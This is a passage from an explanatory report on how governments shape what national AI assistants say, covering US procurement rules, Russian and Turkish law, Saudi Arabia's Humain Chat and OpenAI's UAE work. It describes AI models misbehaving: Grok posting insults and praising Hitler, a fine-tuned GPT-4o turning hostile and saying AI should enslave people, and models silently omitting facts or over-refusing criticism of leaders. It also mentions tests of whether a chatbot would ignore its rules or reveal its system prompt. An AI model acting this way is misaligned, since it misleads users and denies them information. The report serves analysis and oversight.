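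The order applies to government purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market. The rules could still affect ordinary users, because a company may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody than to maintain a separate federal version. They would also apply if the federal government bought an assistant for the whole population, as Malta did, because the guidance covers any language model an agency buys for any purpose.

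A developer may build a political judgement into a model if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it. Vendors can meet this condition by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results, so a model with an openly stated slant could be acceptable. But disclosure works best for a system prompt, which anyone can read. Post-training can leave a model with preferences that even the developer does not know about and so cannot disclose.

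#### From principle to contract

The guidance came in December 2025, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). This is the White House budget office. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For sensitive uses, an agency can also request:

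- system prompts, and the types of answer that filters block;
- the results of bias tests, and the methods behind them;
- details of any training that took place outside the United States;
- any changes made to comply with the rules of another government.

The last item is relevant to national assistants because, if OpenAI changed a model to satisfy Emirati law and then offered it to an American agency, the agency could ask what had changed. Read literally, the item also covers changes made for any American state, such as California, because it refers to any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The answers go to the agency, but the memo does not require anyone to publish them.

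The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) had issued guidance for its own contracts by May.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many federal agencies, took most of 2026 to write a standard contract clause. An early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further than the order. Under the draft, according to the law firm Baker Botts, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Baker Botts linked this rule to a dispute in which a vendor refused to accept "any lawful use" of its model by the Pentagon and lost its place on a federal purchasing list. The firm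 also saw a conflict between the rule and the demand for truthful answers. A model sometimes declines because it has no reliable answer, and a ban on refusals could lead it to guess.

Companies also objected to a revised draft. The critics included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the disputed parts, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

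The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and is noticeably milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements have mostly disappeared. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. If the government ends a contract because the vendor broke it, the vendor pays no more than 25 percent of the value of the affected order towards removal costs.

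The government still kept considerable power. It may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it may suspend a model at any time. A vendor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

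One day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon issued its own instructions, which still require the principles by name. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that John Tenaglia, who is responsible for contracting policy, called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. He supplied template contract language that each part of the military can adapt to its own purchases. A company selling one AI model to several agencies may therefore have to satisfy differently worded rules about the same answers.

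### Who decides what is neutral

Courts have interpreted most bans on illegal content for years, but "neutral" has no comparable legal meaning for a chatbot's answers, so somebody has to decide case by case which answers qualify.

Suppose a user asks why Black Americans earn less on average than white Americans. A well-informed answer would probably mention schooling, location, family wealth and discrimination. One official might mark the mention of discrimination as dogma, because the order names systemic racism as a DEI concept. Another might mark an answer that omits discrimination as suppressing facts. The truth-seeking principle doesn't settle which official is right, since researchers disagree about how much each factor explains.

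The American rules leave this decision to the agency that buys the model. The vendor gets a reasonable period to correct a violation, but the government writes the rule and judges whether the model's answers comply. A later administration could keep the wording and apply it to different beliefs. The budget office's version of the neutrality principle already makes this easier by leaving out the words "such as DEI".

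Defenders of the order rightly point out that a government that buys a model without conditions still gets the company's political judgements, and no voter chose the company. This is a strong argument for having some rule, but it supports a published standard and an independent judge at least as well as it supports leaving the decision to officials who answer to the president.

They can also point out that some cases are easy. A picture of medieval Vikings that doesn't resemble medieval Vikings is clearly a mistake, but a rule about accuracy already covers such mistakes. The neutrality principle matters mainly in hard cases, where reasonable people disagree about the facts or about which facts to mention.

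The most practical reply is that a tester can look for unequal treatment without deciding who is right. The budget office's memo mentions pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for a speech in favour of a Republican tax bill, then for one in favour of a Democratic bill, and see whether the model helps equally with both. Suppose that out of 100 such pairs, the model writes both speeches in 83 and neither in 7. In the other 10 pairs it writes only one, which is the Democratic speech nine times and the Republican speech once. If the model treated both parties alike, each of those 10 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

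2 × (1 + 10) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 2 percent.

This is fairly good evidence of unequal treatment. It works well for writing requests, where fairness plausibly means giving both sides the same help, but less well for factual claims. If one party's bill would raise the deficit and the other's would not, an accurate model must describe them differently, and a tester who penalizes every difference would reward false balance. Somebody also has to choose the pairs. A test with only two sides treats the two large parties as the whole range of opinion, which is of little help to libertarians or socialists.

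### Traditional values in Russia

The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, passed an AI law on 8 July 2026. The law creates two kinds of officially recognized model, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). A "sovereign" model is one that a Russian company develops, fully controls throughout its life and runs in Russian data centres. A "national" model must also come from a Russian company but may contain foreign open-source parts. Both kinds must comply with Russian law and with the country's traditional moral and spiritual values.

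According to *俄国家杜马通过人工智能监管法案* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the law covers foundation models with at least a billion parameters that can match or exceed people at intellectual tasks, and both kinds of recognized model need confirmation that they fit the law and the values.

A presidential decree of November 2022 lists the traditional values, which include patriotism, a strong family, collectivism, human rights and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The list is so broad that it determines very few answers. Someone who asks an assistant whether to refuse military service could get one reply based on patriotism or a different one based on human rights, and both would rest on official values. Whoever confirms that a model complies can decide which value takes priority, and that decision is unlikely to favour a user who wants to refuse.

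The law gives companies good reasons to seek recognition. Developers get access to state data for training, and the government may require its own information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only sovereign or national models. Russia would therefore use its power as a buyer, much as the United States does. However, a Russian vendor has to fit its model to an official list of values, while an American vendor has to avoid favouring an ideology. If Russia gave its people an assistant through a government system, it could limit the choice to models that had passed the values check.

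The law also requires labels on sound and images that large models generate. Xinhua's account does not mention a labeling requirement for text, so a written answer about the war in Ukraine might carry no label.

Companies have time to adapt because the rules on recognized models and labels were due to start on 1 March 2027, and existing systems that keep their data in Russia are exempt until September 2032. The day after the Duma's vote, the law still needed approval from the upper house and the president's signature, according to the newspaper Izvestia in *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* (2026).

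### Labels in South Korea and the European Union

The two main national assistants operate under laws that contain little about political content. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires a company to tell people beforehand that a service uses generative AI and to label what the AI produces. The three operators of AI for All will have to do both.

Malta belongs to the European Union, whose AI Act contains a similar duty in Article 50. A company must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and it must mark generated content in a form that software can detect. Article 5 also bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. This ban would be hard to use against an ordinary slanted answer. A Maltese user who got a flattering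 account of a minister would need to show the technique, the serious distortion of her behaviour, and the actual or likely harm.

These duties interfere much less with answers than the Russian or Chinese rules do, and they help people who might mistake a chatbot for a human official. But a Korean who opens an AI assistant already knows a machine is answering. She would learn far more from reading the instructions the company or the ministry gave it. The American budget office's list of optional disclosures is closer to what she needs, but vendors make those disclosures to agencies, not to users.

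### General law in the Gulf

The Gulf states' AI-specific guidance is mostly non-binding, but their ordinary criminal law can apply to a chatbot's answers. Article 6 of Saudi Arabia's 2007 Anti-Cyber Crime Law covers anyone who produces, prepares, sends or stores online material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law punishes false news and content that damages the state's reputation, and makes it an offence to create or modify a bot to spread false news. Both countries also have laws against insulting religion.

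If a student in Riyadh asks an assistant for the main arguments against the existence of God, a prosecutor could argue that the company produced material harming religious values and that the student stored it. A philosophy teacher elsewhere would consider the request routine. Saudi law contains no list of permitted questions and sets no minimum score, so the company and the student have to guess what is allowed. A company with staff in the country will probably be cautious.

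China's standard at least limits refusals. Under general criminal law, a company risks prosecution for answering too much but faces no legal penalty for refusing too much.

### Turkey's orders against Grok

Turkey has repeatedly used general internet law against a chatbot. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is part of the social network X, where users can question it in a post and everyone can read its reply. In July 2025, after an update that made its answers less filtered, Grok posted vulgarities about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother. Other posts insulted religious values and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Grok also praised Adolf Hitler in posts unrelated to Turkey, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* (2025).

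Ankara's chief prosecutor asked a court for restrictions on Grok, citing a threat to public order. The 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace in Ankara, a single-judge court, granted the request on 9 July, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). The order covered 50 posts. *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, by Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), found that X deleted some and hid the rest from users in Turkey. The chatbot itself stayed available. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the prosecutor also opened an investigation under laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison.

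The transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, threatened to ban Grok completely if necessary. He argued that AI is software that acts within the limits people give it, so it is "unacceptable for it to insult people upon request". Officials had already met X's representatives and asked them to remove some of the posts. xAI announced that it had taken steps to stop hate speech before Grok posts it. These steps may have changed Grok's answers far beyond Turkey. Turkish pressure was probably not the main reason for them, because Grok's posts about Hitler had caused an international scandal at the same time.

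Poland also objected to Grok that day, over offensive comments about its politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. The digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, promised to report xAI to the European Commission and argued that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". This argument is weaker than it seems, because readers have an interest in receiving information even if the chatbot has no rights. But the Polish government was asking an outside body to investigate and possibly fine X, whereas the Turkish court blocked the posts immediately.

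#### How the blocking law works

The Turkish court acted under Article 8/A of the internet law, which is meant for urgent cases. A judge can order content removed or blocked to protect national security, public order, public health or people's lives, or to prevent crime. The president's office or a ministry can also ask the telecoms regulator to act before any judge has seen the case. Companies then have at most four hours to comply. The regulator must seek a judge's approval within 24 hours, and the judge must rule within 48.

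The association, known as İFÖD, counted 179 decisions under this article in 2025, covering more than 6,300 web addresses, up from 71 decisions and 828 addresses in 2024. Turkey's Constitutional Court has told judges to use the article only when a violation is obvious at first sight. İFÖD found that none of 1,388 decisions between 2020 and 2025 applied this test. The association campaigns against internet censorship, but it cites many of the decisions by court, date and number, so others can check its work.

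#### Answers about officials

Most people could live without the vulgar posts. Other orders against Grok concern information that voters have good reason to want. Turkish courts blocked at least 12 more of its posts in four cases between February 2025 and August 2026, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*, which draws on an analysis by the monitoring group Expression Interrupted:

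- four posts about a deputy minister's relative who allegedly got a civil service job without the required exam;
- three about alleged stock market manipulation involving another deputy minister;
- three about an appointment at a university named after Erdoğan;
- two about alleged fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of a lawmaker from a party allied with the government.

The earliest of these orders came five months before the July 2025 order that Reuters described as Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool. It is hard to see how a relative's exam results threaten national security. Some of the allegations may be false, and a chatbot can spread false rumours, but a correction or a libel case would deal with that.

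One order against posts about a deputy minister and the stock market also covered 177 news reports, as the title of Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court* indicates. A government that blocks news articles also has a reason to block a chatbot's summaries of them, because the articles are usually still available abroad. An assistant that searches the web from a foreign data centre could repeat their contents to a reader in Turkey.

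These orders depend on the company's cooperation. In September 2025 a court ordered the blocking of Grok's whole X account. X had not complied when Bianet published *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, and İFÖD later reported that X had not hidden that account or the account of Ask Perplexity, another AI service. X could ignore these orders while complying with the one about 50 posts, but a company that depended on a Turkish government contract would find it harder to ignore them.

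The court could list the 50 posts because each had a public address. An answer in a private chat has no such address, and the next person who asks will get a newly written answer. To stop an assistant from repeating the diploma story, a court would have to block the whole service or make the company filter the subject or retrain the model. The lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that preventing AI systems from responding to particular subjects could amount to censorship in advance. In Turkey the authorities needed a court order for Grok's posts, and İFÖD could record that order. A government that pays for its own assistant could privately ask the operator for a filter, and outsiders might never learn about it.

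## Where a government's preferences enter the system

A filter is one of several places where a government can change what an assistant tells people. Some of the others take months and millions of dollars to change, and some take minutes.

Take an invented country whose president started a costly war, jailed several critics and gave a cousin the contract for a new railway. A student asks her national assistant for a critical essay about the president. If the government's preferences get in the way, she could receive:

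- an honest notice that the country's law restricts criticism of the president, so the assistant will not write the essay;
- a refusal without a reason;
- a fluent essay that regrets the slow pace of school reform and leaves out the war, the critics and the cousin.

All of these follow the government's preference over hers, but they differ in what she learns. The notice tells her that the law is the obstacle, so she can look elsewhere, while a refusal without a reason leaves her guessing. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, asked three Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, a writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention. None gave any information. According to RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the reply was that no answer was possible "for the time being", followed by a suggestion to change the subject.

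The fluent essay is the worst result for the student because she thinks she has what she asked for. Researchers can still detect this by counting omissions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) measured which human rights and criminal matters models left out when they described political figures, and repeated the questions in languages including Arabic, French and Russian. A tester could request the student's essay 100 times each from the government's version of a model and the ordinary version. If the cousin appears in 60 of the ordinary essays and 5 of the government's, chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

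A chatbot's refusal to criticize a government doesn't by itself prove that the government asked for it. OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026) describes a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The study found that major chatbots refuse more often to criticize leaders of restrictive countries such as China and Saudi Arabia. The chatbots included Claude, which was not built by a Saudi agency.

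### The layers compared

| Layer | What changes | Who controls it | Cost of a change | Reliability | What users see | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The network that everything else builds on | Its developer; the buyer chooses among models | Very high to build, low to download | Broad effects that are hard to predict | Sometimes its name | Switch models and repeat the later steps |
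| Training data | What the model knows and which views it has met most | Whoever collects the text | High | Strong where one side wrote most of the text | Almost nothing | Retrain, or add the missing text |
| Post-training | Tone, refusals and emphasis | The developer | Moderate, mostly people's time | Good on familiar questions, weaker on new ones | Refusals, but rarely slant | Go back to a saved version or train again |
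| System prompt | Standing instructions | The operator | Minutes of work | Fair; the model may apply it unevenly | Usually nothing | Edit the text |
| Search sources | Which pages the assistant can read | The operator, and anyone who can block websites | Low | Strong for recent events | Links, if the assistant shows them | Change the list |
| Output filter | Which answers get through | The operator | Low to moderate | Good for exact words, poor for meaning | A blocked answer | Switch it off |
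| Notice | What users learn about a restriction | The operator, within the law | Almost nothing | Good if the system can detect the restriction | The whole text | Edit the text |

A new government could delete a line from the system prompt on its first day, but it would have much more trouble finding out what its predecessor had trained into the model.

### Humain Chat's base model and training data

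Saudi Arabia's Humain Chat illustrates how much developers settle before anyone writes a system prompt. The app launched in August 2025 and runs on ALLaM 34B, an Arabic and English model. The ALLaM family began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency. According to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*, the state-owned company Humain took over the project in May 2025 and still works on it with SDAIA. Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia launches Humain Chat, its most advanced Arabic AI* reported that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chaired Humain's board, which also included senior government leaders. Humain and the government are therefore unlikely to want different answers about the royal family.

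#### Foreign foundations

Most of the early ALLaM models were built on an American model. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes how SDAIA's team started with Llama 2, an open model from Meta already trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained it on up to 1.2 trillion more in Arabic and English. The team also trained one small model from scratch on 5.2 trillion tokens. Training the whole family took about 5 million hours of chip time, which would cost 10 million dollars at an illustrative price of 2 dollars an hour.

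Humain trained the 34B model from scratch, according to Middle East AI News, but has since commissioned a model built on a foreign one. In September 2026 it announced humain-m3, a 428-billion-parameter model delivered by the Chinese company MiniMax, GDN Online reported. The model is a version of MiniMax's M3 trained further on more than 1 trillion Arabic tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026).

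In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, the analyst Chen Jing argued that a base like this gives the Saudi side infrastructure it can control, at a manageable cost. Humain can control whatever it adds, but nobody can read through 428 billion parameters to find the preferences that came with them. MiniMax has to follow Chinese output rules at home, so its base model might avoid subjects that are sensitive in Beijing, although there is no obvious reason it would protect the student's president. An American base isn't neutral either. OpenAI's support pages describe ChatGPT as "skewed towards Western views", according to Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot*.

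Switching base models is becoming easier. Humain wants business customers to be able to swap models without rebuilding their systems (Middle East AI News, 2026). *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) reported that a model with 3 trillion parameters was due to become available in Saudi Arabia in December. If Humain put a new model behind its chatbot, the chatbot would lose the old model's preferences, and the developers would have to repeat the post-training. Users might notice that the app was faster but not that its preferences had changed.

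#### Arabic text that began in English

In *Powering the Next Generation of AI*, Humain advertises that ALLaM 34B was built with more than 500 billion Arabic tokens and 394,000 Arabic books. The company presents the model as grounded in Saudi values and history, but Arabic text does not always express an Arab point of view. SDAIA trained its 2024 models on 540 billion Arabic tokens, half of which were machine translations of English websites, books, science papers and Wikipedia. Humain has not said how much of the 34B model's Arabic text was translated.

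Translation could help the student. If only foreign newspapers reported the railway contract, the model's Arabic training data might still include a translated English article about it. Untranslated Arabic text could have the opposite effect, because 14 percent of the untranslated Arabic text used to train the 2024 models was news, and governments control or influence much of the Arab press.

The government also helped collect the text in ALLaM's dataset. More than 400 experts and 160 government organizations contributed to it, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). Many of their contributions may have been ordinary laws, textbooks and statistics, which a national assistant needs. Outsiders cannot check, because SDAIA has not published the data. In 2024 its team was still auditing the data and could not say when or whether it would share any.

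### Who chose the preferred answers

In its launch statement, Humain (2025) wrote that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators had helped refine ALLaM 34B, and claimed "deep alignment with Islamic, Middle Eastern, and cultural nuance". We can't tell from these numbers whose values the model learned, because the statement does not explain who chose these people, what instructions they had or what happened when they disagreed. Even if 600 religious scholars, dialect specialists and doctors had greatly improved the model, a few officials could still have decided how it writes about a king.

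SDAIA's 2024 paper describes how the team trained the model, first on about 6 million sample instructions and answers. Local institutes that specialize in subjects such as history and politics helped provide some of the Arabic material. The team then collected 25,854 comparisons, each consisting of a question, an accepted answer and a rejected one, on subjects including religions, Middle Eastern culture and human rights. People checked every accepted answer, and everyone listed on the paper worked for SDAIA. Staff of a government agency therefore had the final say over what counted as a good answer about human rights, and the paper does not describe their criteria.

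The training method, direct preference optimization, makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. If π₀ is the probability that the model gave to an answer before this training and π is the probability it gives now, the method adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −ln σ(0.1 × [ln(π(accepted) ÷ π₀(accepted)) − ln(π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected))]),

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the accepted answer becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49.

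Suppose a reviewer accepts a respectful essay about the president and rejects one that mentions the cousin. The formula contains the probabilities of the two essays but not the reviewer's reason for preferring one, so the model might learn to leave out this cousin, to avoid naming politicians' relatives, or to be more polite about powerful people.

Changing a model this way is fairly cheap. At ten minutes each, SDAIA's 25,854 comparisons would take about 4,300 hours, or two to three years of one person's work. The computing costs far less than the original training, so a ministry could easily afford it even without the budget to build a model.

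The team's quality checks would also have missed a polite omission. Human evaluators compared ALLaM with other models on seven subjects, including politics. Their instructions defined a good answer as coherent, grammatical, reasonable, in the right language, and free of toxicity, hate speech and bias. The criteria did not include completeness, so evaluators could have preferred a well-written essay about school reform to a clumsier one about the war.

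### Instructions, search results and filters

Developers often use several layers for the same purpose. For example, *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic models from a university in Abu Dhabi and its partners, covers safety work in the training data, in fine-tuning and in prompting. An instruction in the system prompt takes the least work. "Treat national leaders with respect" would take a few seconds to write, but the model might produce a mild essay one day and a sharply critical one the next. An instruction also can't restore knowledge that the base model lacks. If the railway story wasn't in the training data, telling the model to be frank won't make it mention the cousin.

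A government's preferences might enter through web search. Humain Chat searches the web, but Humain describes what it searches only as "different sources on the web". The choice of sources matters most for recent events, which the model's training data does not include. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) asked the chatbot what was new in Jeddah that day. It replied with a long bulletin on the weather, achievements, security events and property developments. Nacar judged the answers accurate, but did not check what other news there was in Jeddah. If the student's assistant could search only the president's own news agency, her essay might be accurate and link to a source for every sentence, but it could still leave out events the agency chose not to report.

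Anyone who builds a cultural filter must decide where culture ends and politics begins. *FanarGuard* (2025) presents a culturally aware filter for Arabic models. Its list of value-laden topics includes blasphemy laws, male guardianship, secularism and Islamic government. Under political sensitivity it lists relations between faiths and the role of religious leaders, but not criticism of rulers. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) uses a wider definition of Arabic cultural safety, which covers potentially unsafe topics in "cultural, religious, or political contexts". A company that used such a definition to decide what to block could remove criticism of a president in the name of culture, even if most of the population agreed with the criticism.

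Even an accurate filter blocks many harmless answers when the forbidden subject is rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 answers criticize the president, and a filter blocks 95 percent of these and 1 percent of the rest. It blocks

0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 99,900 = 1,094

answers, and 999 of them, or 91 percent, have nothing to do with criticizing the president. Users would soon notice, so an operator may prefer post-training.

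#### Why an honest notice is not always possible

When a filter blocks an answer, the software can record which rule it applied, so the operator can tell the user which law applies with almost no extra work. Showing an apology instead is the operator's choice. OpenAI plans to name the law for ordinary ChatGPT users in the Emirates.

When the slant comes from training, no separate component detects it. A model that learned to avoid the president's relatives has no record of the essay it would otherwise have written, so the assistant cannot reliably warn the student that something is missing. The developer could publish a general statement, such as that reviewers preferred respectful answers about national leaders, but this would cover only what the developer did on purpose. If the press rarely mentioned the cousin, the developer may not know there is anything to disclose.

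### What outsiders have tested

Nacar, who works in Riyadh, ran the most detailed outside test of Humain Chat. He gave the chatbot 23 prompts, five times each. Three AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) scored the 115 answers from 1 to 5, and people then checked a sample. The chatbot scored 4.92 for general writing and 4.54 for safety. Its dialect results are puzzling because the overall score is 4.21, but the scores for the five individual dialects average only about 3.5.

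None of Nacar's categories covered political criticism. The safety prompts mostly tested whether the chatbot would ignore its rules, reveal hidden instructions or invent an answer to an impossible question. The chatbot resisted well, which protects users from people who want to misuse it, but also means that users cannot get the chatbot to tell them what its system prompt contains.

| Humain's claim or silence | Outside evidence |
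|---|---|
| The most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world | The AI company Cohere confirmed this on one exam-style test; Cohere and Humain also have plans to build Arabic models together |
| Fluent in many dialects | Nacar found Levantine and Moroccan weaker than Saudi and Egyptian dialects |
| Aligned with Islamic and Middle Eastern culture | No known independent test |
| Refined by 600 experts and 250 evaluators | Nobody outside has described who they were or what they decided |
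| No public statement on criticism of the king or government | No known published test |

Culture is hard to test well. According to IBM's *ALLaM 1 13b instruct model card*, an earlier ALLaM model was tested for Arabic cultural alignment with 8,710 true-or-false questions written by OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, an American model. A high score might reflect knowledge of Arab culture, or agreement with gpt-3.5-turbo's portrayal of it.

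The lack of evidence on how Humain Chat handles political criticism has practical causes. At launch, only people inside Saudi Arabia could use the app, and a tester there who stored insults to the king could break the country's cybercrime law. Bloomberg raised the possibility that Humain Chat complies with state censorship, and Gizmodo called this "unquestionably true", but neither reported a test. Some restriction is likely, given the company's ownership and Saudi law. It is not known whether a user in Riyadh would be told about the restriction, get a vague refusal, or get a fluent answer that leaves out the criticism.

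### Side effects of training values into a model

The same parameters store a model's manners and everything else it has learned, so training on one subject can change its behaviour on another. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The training data did not mention politics or ethics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

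The apparent reason for an answer therefore matters when training a national assistant. Examples in which the assistant openly declines to answer and names a law could teach the model to follow that law, while examples in which it quietly misleads the student about her president could teach it that misleading users is acceptable. It might then mislead her when she asks about a medicine. No one has shown that political omissions spread in this way, but a government would be wise to test for it before giving the model to millions of people.

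*Jais 3* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can erode a model's general abilities, and that even fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken its safety training. In early experiments, SDAIA's team found that the quality of ALLaM suffered when only 0.1 percent of the comparisons were faulty, for example because someone had swapped the accepted and rejected answers. A few bad samples could leave the model repeating itself or producing nonsense. A ministry that added some hastily written examples before an election could therefore damage the model in ways it didn't intend.

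#### When training does not carry over

A government can also end up with less control over the assistant's answers than it wanted. Post-training teaches a model through examples, and people will make requests that no example covers. A model that has learned to decline a critical essay about the president might still write a frank obituary of a railway engineer that portrays the president's cousin as the villain. Developers can add more examples, but each round raises the risk that the model will refuse harmless questions about railways.

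A model may follow a restriction less consistently in some languages than in others. *Jais 3* reports that three open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba scored between 6.9 and 14.7 percentage points lower in Arabic than in English on the same exam questions, and that several models used software tools less accurately when the request was in Arabic. Models also tend to do worse in Arabic dialects than in formal Arabic. These results concern ability, but there is little reason to expect behavior to carry over perfectly between languages when knowledge does not. Nacar found that Humain Chat sometimes replied in English to a question in Saudi dialect when it seemed to be searching the web. A restriction that developers trained mainly in formal Arabic might apply unevenly to such replies.

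A dissident might welcome that, but protections for users can fail in the same way. If developers used formal Arabic to train the model to respond carefully to someone thinking of suicide, a Moroccan teenager writing in dialect might get a worse answer than a fellow citizen writing in formal Arabic, though both have the same rights.

Developers know some ways to limit the damage. The Jais 3 team mixed the base model's original training material into the new Arabic text so that the model would keep its earlier skills. Using a larger model also helps. SDAIA's smaller models lost some of their English when they learned Arabic, while the largest improved in both. These methods protect general abilities, which developers routinely measure, but few developers check whether a model has become less willing to mention politically sensitive facts, such as those about a politician's cousin.

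Publishing intermediate versions of a model would let others measure the effect of each training stage. The Jais 3 team released its six models as they stood after every stage of training, along with samples of the data. Anyone with enough computing power can put the student's request to each version and see at which stage the war, the critics or the cousin disappeared from the answer. Nacar could reach ALLaM 34B only through the finished app, so even a clear omission in its answers would not have shown which layer caused it.

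## What AI companies allow governments to change

A government that buys a finished assistant from a foreign company has to ask that company for changes, whether it wants better Arabic or less criticism of its leaders. OpenAI has published rules about which changes it will make. The United Arab Emirates is their hardest test so far, because its government reportedly hopes for a version of ChatGPT that follows the monarchy's political line.

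### OpenAI's agreements with the Emirates

In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want their own AI infrastructure. OpenAI (2025) offered to help partner countries build data centres and to give their citizens a "customized ChatGPT", adapted to their language and culture. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre project. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it said includes preventing governments from using AI "to amass control".

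The first partner was the Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties. OpenAI announced the agreement, Stargate UAE, later that month and described the programme as "rooted in democratic values". OpenAI would build a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirates would also invest in Stargate sites in the United States.

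G42 is an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the ruling family. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, and leads the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

On 6 February 2026, Albergotti reported in the news outlet Semafor that OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT tuned to the United Arab Emirates' language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the government's own use. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI would make the changes through post-training because retraining the whole model would cost too much.

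The claim about politics has weaker support than the rest, and it comes from one unnamed person who worked on the project. That person said the Emirates hopes the chatbot will express political views consistent with the monarchy's, which does not show that OpenAI agreed to this.

It is unclear whether the government has received the tuned version. The state news agency's account of Abu Dhabi's agreements with OpenAI of 2 November 2026, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), refers only to OpenAI's models in general, although the agreements would have been a natural occasion to mention the tuned version. Essaid reported that a senior official told The National the partnership began early in 2026. That is about when Semafor published its article, but the official may have meant a different project. Outsiders' knowledge of how the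 tuned version behaves therefore comes from plans rather than from its answers.

The November agreements show how widely the Emirati state now uses OpenAI's models. The state oil company, ADNOC, will use them in its operations and investment decisions, and Mubadala, a sovereign investor, will use them to find opportunities and assess risks. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to government, businesses and schools, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*.

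The best-documented use is also the least worrying politically. Abu Dhabi has translated some of its regulations into a form that software can read, and an AI system checks applications for permits and certificates against them. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, so if the system flags a shipment of cheese, an official can read the rule and disagree. The system follows the government's preferences openly. If OpenAI trained a political line into a chatbot, officials could not trace the chatbot's answers to a rule in this way.

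### A promise about tone and facts

OpenAI published its localization policy on the same day as Semafor's report. Company officials had spoken to Semafor, so they probably knew the article was coming, but it isn't known whether OpenAI published the policy in response.

OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that localization may change ChatGPT's language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, it must state in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing that information. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds.

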